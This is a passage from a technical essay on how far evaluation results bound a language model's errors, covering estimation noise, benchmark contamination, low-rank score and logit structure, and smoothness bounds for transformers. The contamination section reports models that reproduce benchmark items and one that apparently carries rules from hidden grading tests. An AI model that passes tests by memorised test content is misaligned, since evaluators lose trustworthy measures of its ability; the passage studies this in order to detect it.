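The estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy. If a model fails 5% of the time on every prompt, both of its answers fail on about four prompts out of 1,600, give or take two. The estimated norm would then typically fall between 0.035 and 0.061, when the true value is 0.05.

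More answers to each prompt improve the estimate, because every pair of answers supplies a product. If F of k answers fail, the average product over all pairs is F(F − 1)/(k(k − 1)). *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) drew 16 answers to each version of a task to estimate a model's accuracy on it, which gives 120 pairs per version. For the model that fails 5% of the time, 16 answers to each of 1,600 prompts would estimate the mean square of 0.0025 with a standard error of about 0.0002. Dividing the same 25,600 answers into pairs for 12,800 prompts would give a standard error of about 0.0004. Using more prompts would be better if failure rates varied a lot between prompts.

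The two answers must be independent. If a system reuses stored replies or runs with a fixed random seed, the second answer copies the first, and the product is again the square of one observed error.

### Training on the test prompts

Memorising the answers to the sampled prompts moves a model's error out of the subspace, just as patching the model on those prompts does. If the error would otherwise have been g, the residual is −g on the sampled prompts and 0 on all the others, so, like the spike, it has almost no mass under μ. Random sampling protects the evaluators from a fixed spike, which is unlikely to coincide with the sample, but not from this residual, which exists only because those prompts were sampled.

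Partial memorisation is enough to make a guarantee false. If a model has an error of 0.2 on every prompt and then memorises three quarters of the sampled ones, the sampled norm falls to 0.1. An evaluator who trusts the subspace and uses ε = 0.5 would conclude that the true norm is at most 0.14. (Choosing between models on the basis of repeated test scores, as in the earlier section on simple classes of tests, can cause milder damage of the same kind.)

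Some recent models have memorised large parts of some tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured the leaks described earlier by letting four base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) continue writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, ERNIE reproduced 85.4% and DeepSeek reproduced none.

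Without credit for leaked items, the ERNIE model's average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it went from first to last among the four. On HumanEval its score fell from 100 to 3.66. These adjusted scores are pessimistic, because the model might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. With 96.3% of the items leaked, the adjusted HumanEval score could hardly have been higher, however able the model was. The count of leaked items includes only word-for-word matches, so a low count doesn't show that a model hasn't seen the test items.

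Finished models show similar signs. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents, is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its list included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden grading tests. An automatic judge found possible hidden rules like these in the model's normal attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. On 89 programming tasks, small changes to the requirements or starting code reduced Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%, although the changed tasks may also have been somewhat harder.

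How much exposure raises a score is a separate question that requires a controlled experiment. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares copies of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first was fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The second was fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3%. A third copy needed 1.2 million clean examples to reach 61.2%. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) summarises studies that mixed benchmark items into the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and concludes that models memorise and use them.

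Singh separated memory from ability more cleanly. He wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers, where the correct answer depended on a secret that nobody could work out from the task. He then fine-tuned two copies each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, giving each copy the secrets for a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy of each model had seen the secret and the other hadn't. The copies that hadn't seen the secret scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Seeing the secret raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language.

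Exposure still raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed the structure of the data or the programming interface. So the residual can cover a small cluster of prompts around each memorised one. Rewording old test prompts is therefore a poor way to remove contamination, since much of the advantage may remain.

Drawing new prompts from μ after training has ended does remove it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which gives advice on benchmark design, recommends keeping a held-out set of items for this purpose and warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Evaluators who have both old and new prompts can also test for contamination. If both sets are random draws from μ and neither has influenced the model, then with 738 prompts in each, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most a 5% chance that the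 two average errors differ by more than 7 percentage points. If the error on the old prompts is lower by more than that, the gap is evidence of contamination. Evaluators would need about 3,600 prompts in each set for a gap of 3.2 points, the smallest of Singh's main effects, to be equally strong evidence.

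## Are language models' errors low-dimensional?

New prompts protect evaluators against memorisation, but the guarantees for subspaces still need the model's error to be close to a weighted sum of functions chosen before testing. Several lines of research report that language models are "low-rank" or "low-dimensional", which sounds like the same condition. The research supports, to different degrees, three separate claims:

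- the scores of many models on many benchmarks have low rank;
- one model's outputs on many prompts have low rank;
- one model's error function lies in a small subspace that evaluators know in advance.

The theorems need the claim about the error function, and evidence for low-rank scores or low-rank outputs does not establish it.

The *rank* of a table of numbers is the smallest number r for which every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows. If the scores of 50 models on ten benchmarks had rank 1, each model's scores would be a multiple of one fixed list of ten numbers, and we could calculate a model's other nine scores from just one. Real tables have low rank only approximately, so researchers usually report how much of the variation a few components explain.

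### Two numbers for 133 benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compiled a table of published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The scores filled 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3%. To estimate the table's rank, they hid some of the known scores and predicted them using approximations of different ranks. The error was smallest at rank 2 and rose for higher ranks.

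In two smaller tables with no gaps, two components explained 97.6% of the variance for 42 models on four benchmarks, and 95.9% for six models on 13 benchmarks. These percentages are less impressive than they look because the tables are so small. After subtracting each benchmark's average, the table with six models has rank at most 5, so its two largest components explain at least 40% of the variance whatever the scores are.

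The larger component tracks general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The other separates long-context and coding benchmarks from agentic search and competition mathematics. Earlier factor analyses that Zeng and Papailiopoulos summarise had similar results. One found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and another found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) extracted a low-dimensional measure of capability from standard benchmarks and related it to the computing power used in training.

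Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the rank-2 structure to build a predictor called BenchPress. It converts percentages to log-odds, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and then fits a general level, an offset for each model and each benchmark, and a rank-2 correction. When half of a model's known scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. It could also predict the rest of a model's published scores from five well-chosen benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points. For 27 newer models, using five scores from each model and a table that predated its release, the median error was 4.83 points.

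That is close to the limit of what the data allow, since running the same benchmark with different evaluation software can shift a score by more than five points. But a benchmark score is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show which ones the model fails. Suppose two models each score 90% on every benchmark, but on one benchmark of 1,000 questions they fail 100 each, with no failures in common. Their rows in the table are identical, so even a perfect rank-2 fit to the benchmark scores would not distinguish them. Yet on the 100 questions the first model fails, its mean error is 1 and the second model's is 0.

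### Predicting a benchmark from a few questions

A table with a column for each question, rather than each benchmark, is closer to what the theorems require. If such a table of expected errors had rank r, every model's expected error would be a weighted sum of the same r functions of the questions, which span an r-dimensional subspace.

*Benchmark compression* relies on this kind of structure to estimate a full score from a few questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) selects questions using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that describes each test-taker by one or more abilities and each question by how its difficulty relates to those abilities. Some of its subsets are a hundredth the size of the original benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that another method, metabench, keeps 3% of the questions across six benchmarks. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models*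 (2026) cites a result in which 100 chosen questions predicted scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of about 14,000 questions, with an average error of about 2%.

For comparison, if a model answers half the questions correctly, its score on 100 random questions differs from its true score by about 4 points on average. Reducing that error to 2 points takes about 400 random questions. Careful selection and modelling therefore cut the number of questions needed from about 400 to 100, but most of the reduction from 14,000 comes from accepting a 2-point error.

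In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested whether such savings carry over to new models. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. They first fitted the methods to a random 75% of the models and tested them on the rest. In a second experiment, they fitted the methods to the weakest half of the models and tested them on the strongest 30%, which is like evaluating a new frontier model using results from weaker ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

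| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Low-rank completion (PCA) | 3.7 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response theory combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
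| Prediction with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The row for low-rank completion is the most relevant here, because that method assumes that a few components fitted to earlier models also describe the new one. For similar models, this assumption reduced the error when 50 questions were used but made no difference with 200. For stronger models, it tripled the error, which was still 9.3 points with 200 questions.

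Suppose none of the weaker models solved the hardest 200 of 1,000 questions. Any weighted combination of the components fitted to their results then predicts that a new model will fail those 200 as well. Even if the method predicted the other 800 results perfectly, it would predict a score of 80% for a model that solves all 1,000.

Of the 11 methods, only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) beat the plain average for stronger models. It predicts the new model's result on every question, averages the predictions, and adds the average difference between the actual and predicted results on the randomly sampled questions. Because of this correction, the estimate converges to the right score even if the predictions are poor. AIPW reduced the error by 12.6% on average with 50 questions, but by only 2.3% with 200.

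BenchPress's good results on models newer than those in the table do not contradict this. The newer models were not necessarily much stronger, and BenchPress could use five of their scores on complete benchmarks. Its median error can also stay low despite large misses, which count fully in the averages that Zhang and colleagues report.

More recent methods still rely on results from earlier models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* improves predictions by using pairs of questions as well as single ones. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) builds low-dimensional descriptions of models from their stored responses, even if the models answered different questions. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on compression and concluded that no compression ratio is safe for every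 benchmark. How redundant the questions are depends on which models have answered them, and a subset that preserves the overall ranking can still reverse the order of two models with similar scores. When a method's conditions do not hold, Ling and colleagues recommend broader random sampling or further testing.

### One ability, a hundred dimensions

Item response theory suggests a small number of dimensions because it describes each model by a few abilities. But the number of abilities is not the dimension of a subspace. In a common version of the theory, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

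1 / (1 + exp(−αθ + β)),

where α and β describe the question. The log-odds of a correct answer depend linearly on θ, but the error does not.

As an extreme case, suppose 100 questions run from easiest to hardest, and a model of ability k answers the k easiest correctly and fails the rest. The number k describes each model completely. But for the 100 models with abilities 0 to 99, no error function is a weighted sum of the others, so any subspace that contains them all has 100 dimensions.

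The best two-dimensional subspace captures about 90% of the total squared size of these 100 error functions, so a researcher could reasonably describe the table as approximately rank 2. But each model's actual error jumps from 0 to 1 just above its ability, while the best approximation to it in that subspace changes by at most 0.04 from one question to the next. The approximation is therefore off by at least 0.48 on one of the two questions beside the jump.

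Real models' failure rates change more gradually, so fewer components might approximate them well. But if item response theory describes the results, the theorems on subspaces do not apply directly. An evaluator would have to show that the resulting error functions are also close to a small subspace.

### One model and a hundred prompt templates

Most compression research compares models, but evidence about a single model is more relevant to that model's error function. Some of this evidence comes from research on *prompt templates*, which are different ways of presenting the same questions. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces PromptEval, which estimates how a model's score varies over a given pool of templates. Ling and colleagues describe the method as evaluating a small, balanced selection of template–question pairs and predicting the results for the others.

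The study tests PromptEval with more than 100 templates, on data from MMLU and two other benchmarks. It also evaluates 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates each. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each model has roughly 1.4 million template–question pairs. A simple item response model would describe all these pairs with about 14,100 numbers, one for each template and one for each question. The log-odds of a correct answer would be the difference between the template's number and the question's number.

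The effects add up as in the medication example, but on the log-odds scale. If a template triples the odds of failure, it raises the failure rate from 1% to about 3% on an easy question and from 50% to 75% on a hard one. The error itself is therefore not a sum of template and question effects.

PromptEval also has a more modest aim than the theorems on subspaces. It estimates how average scores are distributed across the templates, including quantiles such as the score that 5% of templates fall below. The paper proves that these estimates converge to the true values as the data grow. A quantile for one pool of templates does not bound the error on a particular question, or for a template outside the pool.

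### Low-rank outputs

Other research looks for low rank within a single model's outputs. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a number, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. In nearly all current models, the last step in computing the logits confines them to a space with as many dimensions as the model's internal state, which is usually far fewer than the number of possible tokens.

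Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether similar structure extends over longer sequences. They built an *extended logit matrix* for each model:

1. Each row stands for a *history*, the beginning of a text.
2. Each column stands for a possible continuation, or *future*, together with one candidate for the token after it.
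3. The entry is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that token after the history and the future, minus the average logarithm over all tokens.

If the matrix has low rank, the model's predictions after one history are a weighted combination of its predictions after other histories. Golowich and colleagues took up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from a dataset, which was Wikipedia text in the main experiments. They kept 50 candidate tokens for each future because the full matrix would have been too large to store.

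They measured the rank using the matrix's *singular values*, which give the size of its components in descending order. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−a). The exponent a was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, and slightly above 1/2 for most of the trained models. For OLMo-1b before training, it was about 0.374.

The value 1/2 matters because the squared singular values, i^(−2a), have a finite sum only if a exceeds 1/2. If it does, then for any chosen accuracy, a fixed number of components is enough to approximate the matrix, however large it grows. Below 1/2, the number needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. The exponent barely changed across the matrix sizes Golowich and colleagues compared, so they expect the pattern to continue in larger matrices.

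The fixed number can still be enormous. Suppose the power law with a = 0.536 held exactly in a matrix with 10,000 rows. The first 500 components would then account for about 76% of its total squared size, and reaching 90% would take about 2,600. With the untrained model's exponent, it would take about 6,800. Training therefore makes a clear difference, but 2,600 dimensions is a lot for an evaluator. In an unlimited matrix, reaching 90% would take about 4 × 10¹³ components. (That number is very sensitive to the exponent. With a = 0.6 it would be about 57,000.)

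Squared size may not be the best measure of how well an approximation preserves the model's behaviour. Golowich and colleagues therefore also measured the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the approximation's. For OLMo-7b, this divergence also fell as a power of the rank, for ranks from 5 to 500.

### Does the structure hold for unusual prompts?

Golowich and colleagues tested this by shuffling the tokens among all the futures, so that each became a random string, and computing a new matrix with the same histories. The relationships between histories were largely the same in both matrices, overlapping far more than random subspaces of the same dimension would. The relationships also overlapped between different models.

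A harder test used these relationships to generate text. The procedure writes a target prompt as a weighted combination of other histories. It then chooses each new token by combining the model's logits after those histories, without giving the model the target prompt at that stage. Over 50 targets, with five continuations of 15 tokens each, its predictions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shorter context. They were still closer when the other histories were also shuffled nonsense, although they were less accurate.

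So the structure extends beyond ordinary Wikipedia prose, but shuffled text is only one kind of unusual prompt. The results are also averages, so they do not show that the combination would predict the model's behaviour on a rare phrase that triggers a failure.

Finding the weights is also a practical obstacle, because the researchers had to run the model on the target prompt followed by many futures. An evaluator who wants to know about untested prompts needs weights that do not depend on the tested model's own outputs. Golowich and colleagues suggest that another model might supply the weights, since the relationships overlap between models, but they leave this to future work.

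### Why low-rank outputs can have complicated errors

Even exactly low-rank outputs would not confine the error to a small subspace, because the error also depends on the correct answers. For example, a model that answers "yes" to 1,000 yes-or-no questions gives the same output every time. Its error function is 1 on every question whose correct answer is "no" and 0 on the others, so it is as complicated as the answer key.

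Turning logits into a score adds another difficulty. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), which formally defines low logit rank, notes that logits have much more structure than the probabilities calculated from them. A grader then scores only complete answers, so if a small change in the logits makes the model name a different drug, the error can jump from 0 to 1, much as it did in the example with 100 questions.

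*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives some evidence that the contrast occurs in real language models. It studies a table of the differences between the next-token probabilities a model predicts and those observed in the training data, with a row for each context and a column for each token. Rows for common contexts get more weight. The paper argues that this table has high rank, even though each training step can change the logits only by a matrix whose rank is at most twice the dimension of the model's internal state. The paper is about how efficiently models learn. Applying its result to evaluation is an inference, because a model's difference from observed tokens differs from a grader's judgement of its answer.

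Evaluators could close part of this gap by including features of the correct answer in the subspace. For the model that always says "yes", the single feature "the correct answer is no" would describe the whole error. Evaluators can compute such features wherever they have an answer key, but they still have to find the features that matter for a more capable model.

### What a good average fit leaves out

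Even if researchers found a subspace that fits one model's error well on average, the bounds in the previous section would still depend on the residual, and common measures of fit can make a harmful residual look small.

If a model's failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts and a subspace explains 95% of the variance, the residual has a root-mean-square norm of √0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.045. If the residual is equally large on the sampled prompts, it adds about 0.11 to the bound on the error's norm when ε = 0.5. For a model whose error has a norm of 0.01, this addition is about 11 times the error itself, so the theorem's bound is too loose to measure that error precisely.

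A small residual norm also doesn't limit the error on the worst prompt, as the earlier example of a spike showed. A small average KL divergence doesn't limit it either, because an average of 0.01 could come from a divergence of 10 on one prediction in 1,000.

A median error is weaker still, since half of all errors are larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because their errors are heavy-tailed, and a few large ones would dominate an average. Medians are reasonable for describing typical accuracy, but a guarantee about a model's worst errors has to account for the large ones.

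### Measuring the dimension of an error function

No published study appears to have measured how well a low-dimensional subspace, fixed in advance, fits a language model's error across prompts. The fit is informative only if researchers choose the subspace before they see the model's answers, because any single error function lies in the one-dimensional subspace of its own multiples.

The medication example suggests how to do this. The researchers could write down three nested subspaces in advance. The additive one has 57 dimensions. Adding an effect for every pair of attributes raises this to 412, and a separate number for each cell raises it to 1,000. The experiment would then go as follows:

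1. Draw 200,000 prompts independently from μ, after the model's training has ended. Use half to fit the subspaces and hold out the other half.
2. Ask each fitting prompt once, and fit a function h from each subspace to the observed errors by least squares.
3. Ask each held-out prompt twice, independently, and use the two observed errors to estimate the mean square of e − h, as in the previous section.
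4. Plot the square root of that estimate against the number of dimensions.

For a model that fails about 5% of the time, noise in the fit adds roughly 0.0005 to the mean square with 1,000 dimensions, and much less with 57. If the fit is good, the held-out estimate has a standard error of about 0.00015. The experiment could therefore detect a residual norm of a few hundredths, but not one of 0.001. Researchers could define the error's dimension at a given tolerance as the smallest number of listed functions that brings the residual norm below that tolerance.

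The plot might never reach a useful tolerance. Suppose that in every cell, the model always succeeds on 90% of the questions and fails half the time on the other 10%, because of some detail that the drug, language and phrasing do not capture. Every cell then has a mean error of 0.05, and even the 1,000-dimensional subspace leaves a residual norm of 0.15, only slightly less than the whole error's norm of 0.158. Adding more drugs or languages wouldn't help, but a single feature for the missing detail would describe the error exactly.

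Researchers could look for spikes by rerunning each held-out prompt on which both answers failed another 20 times. If the model failed 5% of the time on every prompt, about 250 of the 100,000 prompts would fail twice by chance, and nearly all of those would pass most of the reruns. A prompt that kept failing would reveal a large residual. If no prompt kept failing, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that prompts on which the model always fails make up at most about 0.003% of the distribution.

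The same design could test a subspace learned from earlier models. Researchers would run perhaps 30 older models several times on each prompt and use the main components of their errors as the functions. They could calculate the functions' values for a new prompt without running the new model. Zhang and colleagues found that low-rank completion failed for models much stronger than the earlier ones, which suggests testing the subspace on such a model.

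## Do similar prompts produce similar errors?

Evaluators who can't name a suitable subspace might still expect a model to make similar errors on similar prompts. If the model correctly answers a question about a 60-year-old who takes 5 mg of warfarin, it will probably answer the same question correctly about a 61-year-old. Evaluators can turn this expectation into a bound by assuming that the error function is smooth.

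### From tested prompts to their neighbours

Suppose d numbers describe each prompt, such as the patient's age, the dose and the length of the question, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Let the distance between two prompts be the largest difference in any of these numbers. The error function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if, for every pair of prompts x and y,

|e(x) − e(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y).

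Now suppose every possible prompt lies within a distance h of some tested prompt. Mathematicians call the smallest such h the *fill distance* of the sample. The error on any prompt differs from the error on the nearest tested prompt by at most Lh, so

worst error ≤ largest error on the tested prompts + Lh.

With L = 0.5, h = 0.1 and a largest measured error of 0.01, no prompt has an error above 0.06. This bound adds Lh to the largest measured error, whereas the bounds for subspaces multiply the measured error by a factor. It is therefore never below Lh, even if every measured error is zero.

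No cleverer analysis of the same measurements could remove the added amount. Take the function whose value at x is L times the distance from x to the nearest tested prompt. It is Lipschitz with constant L, it is zero on every tested prompt, and it reaches Lh somewhere. (If Lh is at most 1, it is also a possible failure rate.)

The number of prompts needed grows exponentially with the number of features, d. A tested prompt covers a cube of side 2h, so with h = 0.1, covering the whole range takes five prompts in each direction, or 5ᵈ in total. That is 125 prompts for three features and about 9.8 million for ten. No smaller set would be enough, because each cube fills only 1/5ᵈ of the total volume. Halving h multiplies the number of prompts by 2ᵈ, to 1,000 for three features and ten billion for ten.

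Random prompts cover the cube less efficiently. With three features and a uniform distribution, about 9,900 random prompts give a 95% chance that every cell of side 0.1 contains at least one. If every cell contains one, the fill distance is at most 0.1.

Noise also increases the number of answers needed, because the bound uses expected errors rather than single answers. If evaluators ask each of the 125 chosen prompts 153 times, for about 19,000 answers in total, and every answer passes, they can conclude with 95% confidence that none of the 125 has a failure rate above 5%. With L = 0.5, the failure rate on any prompt is then at most 10%.

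### What more smoothness buys

A Lipschitz constant describes the error function at its steepest, even if it is flat almost everywhere else. *Sobolev* bounds use an average of the slope instead. Rieger, Schaback and Zwicknagl, in *Sampling and Stability*, derive the simplest one for a single numerical feature. From any prompt x, move to the nearest tested prompt, which is at most h away. Along the way the error changes by the integral of its slope, e′. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that integral is at most √h times the square root of the integral of e′², and therefore

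worst error ≤ largest error on the tested prompts + √h · √(∫ e′(t)² dt).

Suppose the error rises by 0.2 as the feature goes from 0.50 to 0.51 and is constant elsewhere. Its steepest slope is 20, so with h = 0.04 the Lipschitz bound adds 0.8 to the largest measured error. The integral of e′² is 400 × 0.01 = 4, so the Sobolev bound adds only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

With d features, we can use higher derivatives too. Write |e|ₖ for the square root of the integral of the squared k-th derivatives. If k is greater than d/2, there are constants C and h₀ such that, whenever h is at most h₀,

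worst error ≤ C · (h^(k − d/2) · |e|ₖ + largest error on the tested prompts).

This is a *sampling inequality*. *Sobolev bounds on functions with scattered zeros* (Narcowich, Ward and Wendland, 2005) studies functions that vanish at every sampled point, and later work extended the result to arbitrary values. The constants depend on k and on the region that the prompts fill, but not on the error function or the choice of tested prompts. *Kernel-based learning of manifold-to-manifold maps from scattered data* (Fischer and Wendland, 2026) gives a current version that also allows fractional k. For the root-mean-square norm, the exponent of h improves from k − d/2 to k, though k must still exceed d/2.

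Rieger and colleagues sketch a proof that shows why higher smoothness helps. In a neighbourhood a few times h wide, a Taylor polynomial of degree k − 1 closely approximates the error, and with a larger k the approximation improves faster as h shrinks. Polynomials of a fixed degree form a finite-dimensional subspace, so enough tested prompts nearby limit the polynomial's size. In effect, they apply the earlier argument for a subspace plus a residual to each neighbourhood separately.

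The neighbourhoods can require many prompts, however. If the error e is a polynomial of degree below k, then |e|ₖ = 0, so the inequality has to bound e by its sampled values alone. This takes at least as many prompts as the dimension of the space of such polynomials. The table gives this minimum for ten features, along with the factor by which the term with h shrinks when h is halved. Halving h takes about 1,024 times as many prompts.

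| Smoothness k | Shrinkage when h is halved | Fewest prompts for the inequality to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | factor of 2 | 3,003 |
| 8 | factor of 8 | 19,448 |
| 10 | factor of 32 | 92,378 |
| 15 | factor of 1,024 | 1,961,256 |

With k = 15, doubling the number of prompts halves the term, even in ten dimensions. But evaluators would have to justify a limit on the fifteenth derivatives of a model's error, and they would need at least two million prompts for the theorem to apply. Rieger and colleagues also cover functions with infinitely many controlled derivatives, for which the term falls faster than any power of h.

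### Why the smoothness must exceed half the dimension

The condition k > d/2 rules out narrow spikes. Suppose the error is a smooth bump of height 1 and width w, and zero elsewhere. Its k-th derivatives are of order w⁻ᵏ, over a volume of order wᵈ. The integral of their squares is therefore of order w^(d − 2k), so |e|ₖ is of order w^(d/2 − k).

For ten features and k = 6, a bump of width 0.01 has |e|ₖ of order 100, and a narrower one has a larger value still. A limit on |e|ₖ therefore limits how narrow a spike can be. For k = 4, the same bump has |e|ₖ of order 0.01, and narrowing it makes the value *smaller*. Any limit on |e|ₖ then allows an error of 1 in a gap between tested prompts. (When k is exactly 5 the bump's value doesn't change with its width, but other shapes of spike still escape the limit.)

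The same threshold appears in the Sobolev embedding theorem, which *Data-efficient Kernel Methods for Learning Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) states beside a sampling inequality. If k exceeds d/2, the function is continuous and its maximum is at most a constant times its Sobolev norm. For subspaces, the Nikol'skii constant also limits how sharply a function can peak.

### How far apart are two prompts?

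Age and dose are numbers, but most of what matters in a prompt is text. The simplest measure of distance between two texts is the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other. But a single edit can change the right answer, for example by turning 5 mg into 50 mg, or "with food" into "without food".

Measuring distance in edits also makes smoothness trivial unless evaluators commit to a small L. Two different prompts are at least one edit apart, so every error function with values between 0 and 1 is Lipschitz with L = 1. With L = 1, the bound is informative only if h is less than 1, which means that the evaluators have tested every prompt.

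A smaller constant doesn't help much. If each edit changed the error by at most 0.02, evaluators could allow h = 5 and add only 0.1 to the largest measured error. But there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and only about 5 × 10²⁷ of them lie within five substitutions of any given string, so covering them all would take at least 2 × 10⁶⁶ prompts. Most of these strings are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the meaningful ones that evaluators could cover instead.

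An *embedding* offers a more useful distance. It represents a text or token as a vector, ideally so that similar meanings have nearby vectors. But embeddings usually have many dimensions. The older language models BERT and GPT-2 represent each token with a vector of 768 numbers. Covering a 768-dimensional cube with h = 0.1 would take about 10⁵³⁷ points, and the sampling inequality would require more than 384 derivatives.

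Real prompts surely fill only a small part of such a space. If they lie on a smooth ten-dimensional surface, the relevant dimension is ten. *Extending Data to Improve Stability and Error Estimates Using Asymmetric Kansa-like Methods* (2025) proves a sampling inequality for such curved surfaces, and Fischer and Wendland use such an inequality to reconstruct functions from scattered data.

Evaluators can also check, without running the model, how well their sample covers the prompts that people send. They draw new prompts from μ and measure the distance from each to the nearest tested prompt. If 3,000 new prompts all lie within 0.1 of a tested prompt, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the distribution lies further away. The Lipschitz bound with h = 0.1 covers the rest.

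The constant L is harder to check. Evaluators can divide the difference in error between any two tested prompts by the distance between them, but the largest such ratio is only a lower limit on L, because an untested pair could have a much larger ratio. If two prompts had the same embedding but different errors, no finite L would be large enough.

We could instead measure distance by meaning, so that two wordings of the same question have a distance of zero. Both wordings have the same right answer, so a change in the right answer can't cause a jump in the error between them. The smoothness assumption is easiest to test in this form, because it implies that rewording a question never changes the error.

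### A theory of text that assumes smoothness

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) assumes that text itself has a kind of smoothness. In its statistical model, the probability of the next token depends on two unknown functions of the preceding tokens' embeddings. One represents general linguistic patterns and is the same for every document, while the other represents context and varies between documents. Both are assumed to be *Hölder smooth*, a condition that generalises Lipschitz continuity. The motivating example is that "I am very glad to" and "I feel really happy to" should have similar continuations.

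They then bound how far a transformer falls short of the true probabilities after training on n documents. Apart from logarithms, one term in the bound is

n^(−2β / (2β + mr)),

where β is the smoothness of the shared function, m is the dimension of the embedding and r is the number of preceding tokens that matter. With m = 10, r = 5 and β = 1, the term is n^(−1/26), and halving it takes 67 million times as many documents. With β = 25, it takes four times as many. Smoothness therefore compensates for dimension here much as it does in the sampling inequality.

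The theory doesn't give evaluators a value of L to use. Its bound concerns average prediction error on new documents, and the smoothness is an assumption about the source of the text, not a finding about trained models. Kong and colleagues also note that any function on a finite set extends to a smooth one, so for text their assumption is meaningful only if the vocabulary grows with the amount of data.

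### How steep is a transformer?

Perhaps we could use a model's architecture to prove that the model is smooth. The main difficulty is *self-attention*, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of transformed token vectors. The weights depend on dot products between the vectors, so the inputs determine both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

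*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily long. When the vectors are long, a slight change in one can move nearly all the attention weight from one token to another. If those tokens' vectors are far apart, the output can change a lot. The paper also proposes a variant, L2 self-attention, that has a finite constant.

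Most transformers contain normalisation layers that limit the size of the vectors. For sequences of n tokens whose vectors have length at most R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n),

where A and V are matrices that the model learns and ‖·‖ is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. This formula covers one unit of masked self-attention, the kind in which each token can use only itself and earlier tokens. If both matrices have norm 1 and n = 100, the limit is about 25 for R = 1 and about 1,740 for R = 10.

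For a fixed R, the limit grows like √n. Castin and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case for unmasked attention at realistic lengths. They also measured the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. For two versions of BERT and an untrained GPT-2, the constant grew only roughly like n^(1/4) on this ordinary text, but it grew like √n on inputs designed to be difficult. For a trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew even faster, apparently because longer passages also had larger vectors.

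The simplest way to bound a model's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. If each of 32 layers had a constant of 25, the product would be about 5 × 10⁴⁴. The model's true constant may be far smaller, but *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that calculating a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. The paper instead presents a modified transformer whose output provably changes no faster than its query, the vector it is processing, as long as the context stays fixed.

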